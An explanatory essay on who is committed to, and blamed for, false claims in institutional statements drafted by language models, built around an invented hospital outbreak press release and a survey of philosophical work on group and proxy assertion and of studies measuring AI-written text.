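# Who Is Accountable for Claims in AI-Drafted Institutional Statements

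## Who takes part in making an AI-drafted institutional statement?

An institutional statement is a text that an organisation issues in its own name, such as a press release, an annual report, a policy paper or an official letter. Press officers or civil servants often write the statements that executives or ministers sign. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of the writing has been done by language models, which are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word. A statement counts as AI-drafted when a language model supplied a substantial part of its wording, however much it is edited afterwards.

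Accountability for such a statement covers both who is committed to its claims and who is to blame if a claim is false. People tend to confuse these questions, but the answers can differ, because a published sentence can commit an organisation to a claim that nobody there checked.

### From request to release

The following case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. A hospital trust (a public body that runs hospitals in the English health service) has had an outbreak of infection on its wards. Journalists are asking about it, and the chief executive wants a statement published by the end of the afternoon.

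The press officer has some emails, a page of figures and the minutes of a meeting at which the infection-control team planned to contact all 214 exposed patients. The press officer pastes these source notes into a language model along with a prompt, an instruction to write a calm 300-word press release in plain English. The model's draft contains the sentence "all 214 exposed patients have been contacted".

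The number came from the plan, and nothing in the notes shows that the calls had been made. The model probably described them as completed because press releases about outbreaks usually do, and a program that continues text plausibly can easily turn an intention into a result. Unless someone connects the model to the trust's records, it has no call log to check the sentence against. By that afternoon the trust had reached 171 patients, and 43 had heard nothing.

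The press officer edits the draft, cutting adjectives and moving the helpline number to the top, but keeps the sentence about the 214 patients because it is short and clear and the number matches the notes. Neither the press officer nor anyone later in the process opens the call log. The medical director, who is the reviewer (the person who reads or checks a draft before release), looks for clinical errors and finds none. The chief executive signs the release, and the press office puts it on the trust's website and emails it to the newspapers. Adoption, the act by which someone with authority issues a draft as the organisation's own words, happens somewhere in those last steps.

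In its *NHS Communications Artificial Intelligence Operating Framework*, written for press and engagement staff in the British health service, the NHS Communications AI Taskforce says that "every output should be reviewed and sense-checked before use" and that people, not machines, are accountable for the result. The invented trust more or less followed the instruction to review, but the mistaken sentence sounded right, so a sense-check would not catch it. Finding the error required checking the draft against another document. The taskforce also tells staff to verify the accuracy of AI-generated content, but its framework is guidance, and it leaves compliance to each local organisation.

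### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) described this kind of divided labour in *Forms of Talk*, arguing that the everyday word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words used to express them. The principal is the party whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content.

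In casual talk one person fills all three roles, so people rarely notice that there are three. In one of Goffman's exceptions, an interpreter translates a politician's speech live. The interpreter is the animator of the translated words, the politician is the principal, and a speechwriter may have been the author of the original. So even before AI drafting, principals did not always choose their own words. Goffman added that a principal acts in some capacity, as the holder of an office or a member of a group, and often says "we" where a private person would say "I". The chief executive likewise signs on behalf of the trust.

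*Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili, 2023) applies the scheme to organisations. On this account, when a spokesperson speaks for a group, the spokesperson is the animator and sometimes the author, while the group is always the principal. Philosophers call this a proxy assertion, in which one party asserts something through another who has the authority to speak for it.

For the outbreak statement, the trust is the principal, and the press office, with its website and mailing list, is the animator. Twenty years ago the press officer would have been the author. Now the model takes over most of that role, though how much depends on the prompt, because Goffman defines the author as whoever chooses both the sentiments and the words. If the press officer had typed "Say that we have reached 171 of 214 patients and are still calling the rest," they would have chosen the content and left only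 the wording to the model. Pasting in a bundle of notes and asking for a press release also leaves to the model which facts to use, how confident to sound and, in this case, whether to describe a plan as already carried out.

The press officer keeps a veto over the draft. Leaving a sentence in place is still a choice, but it can involve less thought than writing it. Someone who writes "have been contacted" must at least have thought that the calls were finished, while someone who reads those words in a tidy draft can approve them without thinking about the calls at all.

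As a reviewer, the medical director fits none of Goffman's three roles. A reviewer neither chooses the words nor sends them out, and the words commit the trust, not the reviewer. Goffman was analysing talk, where nobody reviews a sentence before the speaker says it.

### Commitment, answerability, blame and liability

To assert something is to present it as true and to commit to it. On Marsili's account, this commitment means that the speaker owes reasons if somebody challenges the claim and is open to sanctions if it turns out false. The sanctions can be purely social, such as a damaged reputation or justified criticism.

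The first component is also called answerability, which means having to give reasons when asked. If one of the 43 patients rings the trust and asks how it knows that everyone has been contacted, the trust owes that patient an answer, and pointing to the draft does not count as one.

"Liability" on its own is narrower than Marsili's sanctions. It means being open to legal or other formal penalties, or to a duty to compensate. If a patient never got a call and became seriously ill, a claim for damages might follow.

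Blame is a judgement that someone fell short of what they should have done. It depends on what that person knew, what they could have found out and whose job it was to check. Commitment does not depend on these things, so the trust is committed to the sentence about the 214 patients from the moment of release, however careful its staff were. The medical director may deserve some blame for approving the sentence, even though the trust is the party committed to it. An employer can also be liable for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong itself.

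The role of luck shows even more clearly how blame differs from the rest. If staff had happened to reach the last 43 patients by that afternoon, the sentence would have been true and nobody would have complained, but the press officer, the medical director and the chief executive would have taken just as little care.

### How common AI drafting is

The NHS taskforce surveyed more than 400 communications professionals for a June 2025 report, and 55% said they used AI tools, according to BABL AI's *NHS Taskforce Charts Course for Safe, Ethical Use of AI* (2025). NHS Providers reported from the same survey that teams found generating first drafts among the most helpful uses, and that informal use was widespread and often outside formal approval processes. Central Banking's *Communications teams use AI mainly for drafting* summarises a 2025 benchmarking exercise in which 47.4% of central bank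 communications teams drafted documents with AI and nearly a quarter reported not using it at all.

Other researchers have measured the texts themselves. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, did not try to judge documents one by one. They estimated a single proportion for a whole body of text. Their method compares writing from before ChatGPT with similar writing that they had a model generate, and uses the differences in word frequency to give any new sentence x two probabilities: P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if a model did. They then treat the collection as a mixture in which an unknown fraction α came from a model, and pick the α that maximises

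Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)].

They applied this to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, dated January 2022 to September 2024. On the distribution service Newswire, the estimate peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% at the end of the period. On PRNewswire, which tends to serve larger companies, it levelled off at about 16.5%. The UN figure rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

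Liang and colleagues also tested the method on blends with a known share of machine text. Its estimates for press releases were always too high, by at most about 3.3 percentage points. For UN releases that contained no machine text, it estimated 2.5%. Correcting for this error would lower the estimate for Newswire from 23.8% to roughly 21%, and the estimate for the UN from 13.7% to about 11%. Liang and colleagues still suggest treating their figures as a lower bound because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited, but the size of that undercount has not been measured.

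Their data stop in September 2024, with adoption apparently flat. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, covers the following year, using 146,239 press releases from 480 US congressional offices, dated 2021 to 2025. Czuma counted em dashes with no spaces around them. Language models use these freely, but keyboards have no key for the em dash, and the Associated Press style that American press offices follow puts spaces around it. The count stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters for four years, then jumped to 0.217 in 2025. Among the 224 offices that appear in every year, it rose from 0.103 to 0.192, so new offices do not explain the jump.

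Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance, including a validation check that the data had to pass. Press releases open with a dateline such as "WASHINGTON —", and that dash is part of the template, so software removed the datelines. The plan allowed leftover dashes near the start of at most 2% of releases, but the actual figure was 4.96%. The study therefore failed its own check, and Czuma calls the interpretation exploratory. The leftover dashes probably had little effect on the result, because most have a space beside them, which excludes them from the main count, and the problem was worst in 2021, before the rise. The size of the effect is a bigger concern. The rate after ChatGPT was 1.55 times the earlier rate, just over the preregistered threshold of 1.5, but averaging the yearly figures instead of pooling all the text gives 1.43, which is below it. The new staff who arrived with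 the new Congress in January 2025 could also explain the increase. It was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

None of this evidence can show that a particular release was AI-drafted, because some people type long dashes out of habit and some users of language models delete them all. The share of releases with at least one long dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%, so the old rate would account for roughly half of the 2025 releases that contained one.

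In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 texts from ten American and Chinese government sources through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector whose maker helped fund the work. Pangram flagged almost no text in 2021, but by April 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, had the highest share, at 13%. Pangram found no sign of AI writing in White House science-policy releases, but the 2026 sample included only five of them.

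The largest measurements cover the whole web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) put the share at 10% of English-language pages in July. Both drew on the Common Crawl web archive and used versions of the same detector. Much of the gap is probably because Visokay and colleagues corrected for text that detectors miss, while Pew reported the pages that its detector flagged. Both found far lower shares on university (.edu) and American government (.gov) sites than on commercial sites.

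| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

These shares include old pages that no model could have written, so they understate the share among new statements. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew found signs of AI authorship in more than a third, across all domains. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. This does not strictly contradict the plateau Liang found in press releases, because Visokay and colleagues count every page still online and Liang counts only new text, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2024 figures as current.

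Newspapers receive many of these statements and pass them on. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) audited 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, and the AI detector Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed the use of AI.

None of the text-based studies distinguishes drafting by a model from editing or summarising, and this matters for the hospital trust. Atkinson and O'Bryan list this distinction among the improvements their approach still needs. A press officer who wrote every claim and asked a model to smooth the prose can leave much the same traces in the text as one who pasted in the minutes and let the model generate the claims.

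## Can an AI system answer for what it drafts?

Suppose one of the 43 patients whom the hospital trust never called writes to complain, and the press officer pastes the complaint into the language model that drafted the release. The model will produce a fluent reply, which may cite the minutes, apologise or offer a corrected sentence. Few philosophers accept that the model is then answering for the claim, though it appears to be. They give different reasons, some of which depend on what language models could do a few years ago.

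Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect the reasons for thinking that chatbots make assertions. People use chatbots as sources of information and would stop if the output were not informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech, since a falsehood counts as an error in reply to a factual question but not in a short story the user asked for. And chatbots will defend a statement against a challenge, explain it, mostly avoid contradicting it and withdraw it when a user shows that it is wrong. Williams and Bayne think these reasons make the idea worth taking seriously but do not prove it.

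### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

A thermometer's readings have a descriptive function because they are there to match the temperature. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and at the end of that stage the only function of its sentences is to be probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further towards some goal. Butlin and Viebahn accept that the outputs may acquire the function of being true when that goal is correctness or "groundedness" (keeping to the evidence supplied). If the trust's model had such training, its sentence "all 214 exposed patients have been contacted" was a malfunction, like a thermometer reading 37 degrees when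 the patient's temperature is 39.

They require that a speaker be open to sanction because they see assertion as a social practice in which speakers who break the norms can be penalized. For this to be possible, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They think chatbots meet the first condition, since people learn how far to trust a given system. Some may also meet the second, because human ratings shape a model's behaviour during fine-tuning. But they think chatbots fail the third, because a chatbot has no interests of its own and so nothing is bad for it.

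To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their tracking, yet it would be odd to say that they had sanctioned it, or that its readings were assertions. Butlin and Viebahn don't give a full theory, but they suggest that to have interests a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current systems do either.

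Their argument holds up better over time than most because it doesn't depend on how well a model writes or reasons. If the press office stops using the model after the outbreak statement, the supplier loses a customer and the press officer loses a convenient tool, but on this view the model loses nothing. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a sanction has to hurt. Someone who thinks a sanction need only correct behaviour could call retraining a sanction, though they would have to explain why correcting the thermometer isn't one too.

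### Authorship, respect and responsibility

Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) reach the same verdict by a different route in *Authorship and ChatGPT*. They describe a student, Alice, who gets an A+ for a paper that ChatGPT produced. Her teacher, in praising the paper, assumes that someone worked at it and could explain it. A teacher can ask a normal author "why did you write that?" and expect a justification, or regret if the passage was offensive. Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that when ChatGPT is the source, there is nobody to answer the question.

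Van Woudenberg and colleagues define an author as someone who engages in "normal writing". Such a person knows that they are writing and what they are writing about, produces a text that is about something, and owns its content. The last condition excludes copyists and compilers, whose words are not their own. An author need not do the typing, since the definition also covers someone who dictates to a secretary or just tells the secretary the substance of a message. A press officer who typed "Say that we have reached 171 of 214 patients" would be an author in this sense. One who pasted in the minutes would be a doubtful case, since the substance of the false sentence came from nobody at the trust.

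In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models cannot transmit knowledge in the way that assertion does. According to Almotahari, people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and cooperation takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act on it. Anyone who has this respect for us is owed it in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe it to language models, so they must lack it. The argument is meant to withstand a common reply, that a computer's airport announcement passes on knowledge in the same way as an employee's, so it hardly matters whether the computer has beliefs or intentions.

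This argument works only for readers who already agree that we owe chatbots no respect. Anyone who suspects that some AI systems have moral standing can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The argument also fits a press release less well than a conversation, because readers cannot steer a release towards what they want to know.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that grasping other people's mental states is a form of causal understanding, and that nobody can perform speech acts (things done by speaking, such as asserting or promising) without that grasp. This kind of argument ages quickly because its first premise is about ability, and evidence about new models can overturn it. Even then, the question of whether an AI system can be sanctioned would remain.

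Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, need only a weaker premise, that machines are not moral agents. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to act, and so to take on responsibility for justifying it to others. Anything that cannot be responsible for its actions therefore cannot assert. They conclude that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only where at least one person accepts responsibility for it. On this view, the outbreak statement's sentence about the 214 patients gave nobody a reason to believe it while it was still in the press officer's draft. It became testimony, a claim offered to readers to believe on the speaker's word, when the trust issued it.

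That seems too strong if "reason to believe" includes ordinary evidence. A reliable thermometer gives a nurse good reason to think that a patient has a fever, and a summary from a model with a good record at summarising minutes gives some evidence about what the minutes contain. But a draft cannot give anyone's word that its claims are true. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that a person who asserts something in public should stake some of their reputation on it.

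### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think both sides of this debate are partly right, and they propose an intermediate category called proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day is doing something close to what an older sibling does in saying "we went to the zoo", but the toddler's grasp of words, other minds and norms is incomplete. Proto-assertion stands to assertion roughly as toddling stands to walking, and Williams and Bayne place chatbots in this category too.

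Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots have many of the disputed capacities in part. In experiments on two of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne read this as a sign of states that are somewhat like beliefs. They also think chatbots are partly open to sanction, since people can assess them against the norms of assertion and some respond to correction. On their view, the self-cleaning thermometer is not a proto-asserter, because it cannot explain its readings, switch between kinds of speech or understand what it displays.

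Mitchell Green and Jan Michel had already objected to ideas of this sort. They doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, because promising and asserting do not seem to come in degrees. Williams and Bayne's view is still attractive because of how children develop, since it would be strange if a child first became able to assert on one particular day.

In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili declines to pick one definition of assertion. Different theories set different requirements for a speaker, and machine output meets them to different degrees, which would explain why people feel that a chatbot asserts in one sense and not in another. On this approach, a well-tuned drafting model does fairly well on theories that define assertion by its aim of truth, but badly on theories that define it by commitment.

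Commitment is the part of assertion that matters for accountability. Nobody holds toddlers to what they say, and calling a model a proto-asserter would not give the 43 patients anyone to complain to.

### Machine speech as proxy speech

If the words have force but the machine cannot be responsible for them, perhaps someone else is. Nickel (2013) proposed this in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, when the best examples of artificial speech were programs that gave driving directions. No engineer has considered the route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk turn by turn, so in Nickel's view the software itself contributes the content. He calls such a system a speech actant, an original source of messages, whether human or not. He places responsibility for the message elsewhere, with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

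Nickel gives the example of a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought whole wheat flour should ask Bart. A machine can likewise speak as a proxy for the person or company that deploys it.

He argued that translation and summarising software is not a source of messages, because it only passes on what its source texts contain. In the outbreak statement, the model relayed what staff had written where it condensed the trust's notes. But the notes gave no basis for changing planned calls to completed calls. The model supplied that claim, and the sentence containing it most needed a person to answer for it.

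Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, develop the proxy idea within the theory of speech acts. They treat assertion as a commitment to the truth of a claim. A proxy can make such a commitment for somebody else, as when a spokesperson announces that a city council has approved money for a bus station. They argue that a machine can fill this role without consciousness, provided it has something like beliefs and objectives. In one of their cases, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses its output.

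They describe machines as proxies for their human creators, which fits the police department's case better if "creators" means the body that deployed the system. It would be odd to say that the developers of a general-purpose language model had told the public anything about infections on a hospital ward. Nickel's version, which assigns responsibility to whoever deploys the system, handles this better.

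Williams and Bayne raise two difficulties for the proxy view. First, in an ordinary chat with a general-purpose chatbot, it is hard to identify the principal, because no person is involved in producing the particular output. This matters less for institutional statements, which an organisation issues under its own name. Second, following Butlin and Viebahn, they distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's words, whereas someone free to interpret the principal's position makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks and can be criticised for getting it wrong. A chatbot does more than read out a script, but treating it as an interpreter brings back all the doubts about whether it can make assertions.

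### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects to the proxy view on different grounds. A responsibility gap is a situation in which someone should be held responsible but nobody is a suitable candidate. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with examples such as a self-learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor. Löhr claims that conversation with chatbots produces a distinct kind of responsibility gap.

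Löhr argues that speech creates duties to particular people. Someone who tells another person that the bank opens on Sundays owes that person, and not the world at large, a true statement and a good reason for making it. The only vocabulary we have for chatbots carries these duties, so we say that the chatbot told us something, promised something or apologised. The proxy view assigns the duties to the company.

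Löhr agrees that this works for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But Löhr imagines a future "Alexa 2.0", a companion that spends its first year learning its owner's habits and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes. You ask it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. Amazon would be liable if the product were defective, but its technicians find no fault, because a device that is still learning is expected to make such errors. We therefore ascribe duties to Alexa, to keep its word and explain itself, that Alexa cannot fulfil and Amazon doesn't have. This leaves a "speech act responsibility gap".

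Critics of earlier responsibility gaps say that many are just accidents, for which nobody need be responsible. Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots, because the words we use for their behaviour already imply that somebody owes something. We can then either stretch the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or concede that they do not speak at all, which would leave us without any language for what they do.

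Löhr argues that Amazon cannot foresee or control the device's output, so resentment towards the company would be misplaced. That is a good reason not to blame Amazon, but a much weaker reason to deny that it is committed to the device's claims. Organisations are committed to many claims that nobody in charge foresaw, including the one about the 214 patients. Löhr's example depends mostly on the manual, in which the company tells buyers not to rely on the device yet. A company that sold the same device with a promise of accuracy would owe its customers an answer, however little control it had over the output.

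### Does the gap reach a drafted statement?

Even if Löhr is right about companions like Alexa 2.0, the outbreak statement is a different case. The 43 patients never talked to the model. The trust addressed them in its own name, and it owes them the truth and its reasons. Humans also controlled the wording, because the press officer could have changed any word before release. When the trust adopted the text, it became the speaker that Löhr's example lacks, and it did so before anyone outside the trust relied on the text.

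There is still a gap inside the organisation. The press officer is in roughly the same position with the model as Löhr's user is with Alexa. If a junior colleague had drafted the release, the press officer could have asked how they knew that the calls were finished. The colleague would have owed an answer and had a reason to care about being caught out, and might have remembered that they were guessing. The model can generate an answer, but it never had the call log, so its answer could not show that the calls took place. Ordinarily a patient's question could pass from the chief executive to the press office to the drafter, each of whom owes an explanation to whoever asked. With an AI draft, the question stops at the press officer, who may not know the answer.

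Sparrow and Flenady warn of the opposite danger, that people may be held responsible for claims they never asserted. This could happen to the medical director, who read the release only for clinical errors.

Löhr's objection is stronger when no human reviews the text before it goes out. Suppose the trust puts a chatbot on its website, a worried patient asks whether everyone has been contacted, and the chatbot replies that they have. The patient is in a conversation, nobody at the trust has read the reply, and the patient would naturally say that the chatbot told them. On the proxy view, though, the trust endorsed the chatbot's replies in advance by deploying it under the trust's name, as the police department did with its system. Any blame would fall mainly on whoever decided to let the system answer unchecked. Matthias similarly allowed that the maker of his lift might be responsible for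 selling it without proper warnings, even if not for the particular half-hour delay.

The trust could try to avoid answering for the replies by disowning them. Nickel anticipated this in 2013 with the example of an airline whose ticketing system misses a price rise. The airline then says that the agreed fares were not binding because they did not reflect its intentions. Nickel expected legal and institutional norms to settle such cases in part, and also to affect how seriously people take what machines tell them. A notice on the trust's website saying that answers may be wrong is a milder way of disowning them. If readers take the notice at face value, nobody vouches for what they read under the hospital's name, which is as close as an institution is likely to come to Löhr's gap.

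*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that a machine should be allowed to make a categorical claim in high-stakes public settings only when it can supply a justification that people can check and contest. The rule is named after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that people could assert a mathematical statement only if they had a proof of it. The trust's chatbot would need the call log to justify any claim about how many of the 214 patients had been contacted, so it would have to answer 171 instead of saying that all of them had been. The rule would give readers something to challenge, though a person would still have to keep the log accurate and respond to challenges.

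### Agents with memory

In their article, accepted in April 2024, Butlin and Viebahn assess systems including LaMDA and Sparrow, early chatbots from Google and its sister company DeepMind. Many AI agents now keep records between sessions. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood describes "stateful" agents on social media that make plans, decide to remember particular people and take notes on them, and sometimes forget to take the notes.

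Memory strengthens the case that an AI agent can be sanctioned. An agent with a stable name builds up a record that other people can track, and it can use its own notes to adjust to a loss of trust without its developer retraining it. Williams and Bayne's reply that sanction comes in degrees is therefore stronger than it was in 2024.

It is hard to say whether losing credibility is bad for an AI agent that keeps notes and has followers. If caring about something only means acting persistently to protect it, an agent that works to keep its followers might care about its credibility. If caring requires consciousness, the notes don't show whether the agent cares. Whoever runs the agent can also usually delete the notes or relaunch it under a new name, so its reputation is weak backing for anyone's claims.

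Memory also makes Löhr's example more realistic. An agent that has spent a year collecting notes in a press office will draft differently from the product its supplier tested, so the supplier has less control over any one sentence and a better excuse when one is false. The press office does not have this excuse, because the notes came from its own work and it can read them.

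## How does a draft become the institution's own claim?

At four o'clock on the afternoon of the outbreak, the sentence about the 214 patients was a draft on the press officer's screen, and nobody could have held the hospital trust to it. By six o'clock it was the trust's claim, although the wording was the same and nobody had learned anything new about the phone calls.

Philosophers have mostly studied this change through spokespeople. Their work carries over to press releases fairly directly, because a release also depends on people whom the group has authorised, though they usually stay out of sight, as Ludwig (2020) notes in *What are Group Speech Acts?*

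### Speaking with a group's authority

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, describes two ways for a group to assert something. In the first, the members coordinate, as when tourists stranded on an island together spell out a call for help in the sand. In the second, which is far more common, a spokesperson speaks for everyone else. The spokesperson can be one person or several, and need not belong to the group. On Lackey's definition of this authority-based kind, a group G asserts a claim p, which belongs to some subject area, if and only if a spokesperson S

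1. reasonably intends to convey p through the content of what S communicates,
2. has the authority to convey information in that subject area, and
3. communicates p in virtue of that authority, as G's representative.

The third condition excludes private talk, such as a spokesperson on holiday telling a spouse what the company has been hiding.

In Lackey's main example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and explains that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, a journalist asks whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has heard of disease X, but the spokesperson answers that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, even though no member of the company believed it or intended to say it. The spokesperson wasn't speaking personally either, since the job is to represent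 the company's view whether or not one shares it, so only the company could be asserting anything.

The release is also the hospital's own claim when staff have read it. The outbreak was within the press office's subject area, the office had authority to speak about it, and the press officer meant to tell the public that the calls were finished. The press officer was what Lackey calls a bad spokesperson, one who has the authority to speak but misstates the group's position through incompetence or negligence. The group has to retract a bad spokesperson's words because they still belong to it. It can disown the words of a rogue spokesperson, who lacks the authority or isn't using it and so speaks only for themselves.

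One important difference is that the spokesperson at the press conference knew what they were saying, whereas a model can put a claim into a release without anyone at the trust noticing. It is then hard to find anyone who meets the first condition.

### Stating and implying

Marsili objects that the first condition is also too broad, because people can intend to convey things that they don't assert. He imagines a company, Nicotella, that learns that the battery in its new e-cigarette can explode. The board tells the marketing division to say only that the smoke is safe, hoping customers will conclude that the device is safe too. Nicotella has misled its customers about the device without stating anything false. But Lackey's conditions classify this as an assertion that the device is safe, and so as a lie, because the company intended to convey that. The conditions also count advice as assertion.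 If a shampoo company recommends its own conditioner knowing that the two work no better together, it implies something false, but it has only given advice.

Marsili's replacement requires the spokesperson to utter an expression with the content p, and by doing so to present p as true and commit to p on the group's behalf. The spokesperson must also have the authority to make that commitment and be acting on that authority. Marsili drops the reference to subject areas because authority can depend on many other things. For example, a vice dean may be allowed to speak for a department only when the dean is away. A hospital press officer might be able to announce new visiting hours on any day but need the chief executive's approval to say anything about an outbreak.

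The sentence about the 214 patients is an assertion on both accounts, because the release states it outright. Suppose the model had written "Our infection-control team contacted patients as soon as it identified the outbreak". That could be true if the team had reached only 171 patients, though many readers would assume it had reached everyone. If the press officer kept the sentence to create that impression, then on Lackey's account, but not on Marsili's, the trust asserted that everyone had been contacted. If the press officer never noticed the suggestion, the trust didn't assert it on either account, because nobody stated it or meant to convey it. The 43 patients the team missed would still be just as badly informed. Marsili allows that Lackey's conditions may still suit testimony, which can work by implication, so a trust doesn't escape criticism for a deliberate hint by choosing its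 words carefully. Unintended hints, which a language model can easily produce, are harder to deal with.

### A role that works because people accept it

Neither definition explains why one person's words should count as another party's. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, answers with the idea of a status function, which is a function something has only because people collectively accept that it does. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, works as money only because people across an economy treat it as money. A spokesperson's role also depends on this kind of acceptance. The group authorises someone to speak for it, the audience understands the arrangement, and what that person says in the role then commits the group.

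Lackey argues against this that a spokesperson needs only the authority, whether or not anyone accepts it. In Lackey's example, a police chief in a deeply sexist town appoints a woman as spokesperson, and she speaks for the department even though the public and the officers refuse to listen to her. Ludwig replies that the relevant community is much larger than the town, because the chief's power to appoint her comes from a legal system that a whole society maintains. The officers resent the appointment but could hardly deny that it is valid. He then imagines a village with no wider legal system, where everyone, including the chief, ignores her and accepts someone else as spokesperson. He says she has the role there by rule but not in fact.

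The disagreement matters little to the trust, a public body whose website is widely recognised as its own. It may matter more to a new organisation, or to a social media account that people aren't sure is official.

Ludwig and Marsili also differ on what the group takes on. For Ludwig, a group that announces something commits itself to treating the announcement as settled when it plans what to do. This works well for policies and promises but badly for mistaken factual claims. If the trust had planned on the basis that all 214 patients had heard from it, the infection-control team would have stopped ringing the other 43. If the team carried on, the trust was acting against its own announcement. Ludwig's test for sincerity is whether a group is committed to acting in line with its words, so the release comes close to being insincere although nobody lied. He adds that insincere announcements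 still bind, because their function is to represent the group as committed. Marsili's notion of commitment, which combines a duty to give reasons with exposure to sanction, fits the case better. If the trust looks for reasons to support its claim and finds only a plan, it ought to correct the sentence, and it can do that while the calls continue.

### Words that nobody at the top intended

Most spokespeople do more than read out a script. Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters when the principal, the party they speak for, explains its views and leaves the wording to them. The principal cannot have intended the particular sentences, since it did not know what they would be, so Ludwig credits it with the gist and the spokesperson with the details. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department, asked how to defeat the Islamic State, began by saying that she thought there were "a few stages". The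 Obama administration thereby asserted that it had a plan in stages, but nobody would report it as having asserted anything about what Harf thought.

Ludwig infers that a principal may disavow anything more specific than what it intended. When Donald Trump's press secretary Sean Spicer said in 2017 that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, people did not take the administration to be committed to his claim.

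Applied to AI drafting, this rule has the awkward result that the vaguer an institution's request, the more it could disown. If the chief executive asked only for a calm press release about the outbreak, then the claim that every patient had been contacted is more specific than anything the chief executive intended, and the trust could apparently disown it as the drafter's choice of words. A press office that pasted in its notes without reading them could disown more than one that specified every fact. Ludwig himself notes that vagueness about a spokesperson's authority lets principals edit the record afterwards.

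A press release is closer to a prepared statement than to an improvised answer, because someone can approve the exact text before it goes out. When former President Obama's spokesman read out a written denial that Obama had ordered the surveillance of any American, the wording itself had Obama's authority. Approving a finished text makes the approver's intention as specific as the text, at least if they have read it.

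For organisations, Ludwig adds a second sense of "intentionally". Members of a large body may not know about a new policy until they hear it announced. People still say the body announced it intentionally, meaning that those with the power to decide followed an approved procedure on purpose. In this sense, the trust could intend a sentence its chief executive never saw, as long as the trust had left the wording to the press office.

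### Speakers as bearers of responsibility

Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, argues that a party is the speaker behind a speech act because it bears the relevant responsibilities, whoever has the intention. For example, a union might send a negotiator with instructions to accept a good enough offer. When the negotiator says yes, the union doesn't yet know what the offer was, so it cannot have specifically intended to accept it. But the union must honour the deal, which on this view makes it the speaker.

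To avoid circular reasoning, Paterson has to explain where these responsibilities come from without assuming that the union was the speaker. On this view, authorising a proxy means taking responsibility in advance for what the proxy will say within certain bounds. A party can also accept responsibility afterwards. If a friend orders your dinner while you are away from the table, you can accept the order as your own when you get back, or object to it.

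A group is a major speaker if it chooses its responsibilities in one of these ways, and merely a minor speaker if they are imposed from outside. For example, if the law lets an unpopular king declare war on behalf of a country that never authorised him, the declaration may bind the country, but it would make sense for its citizens to work against it.

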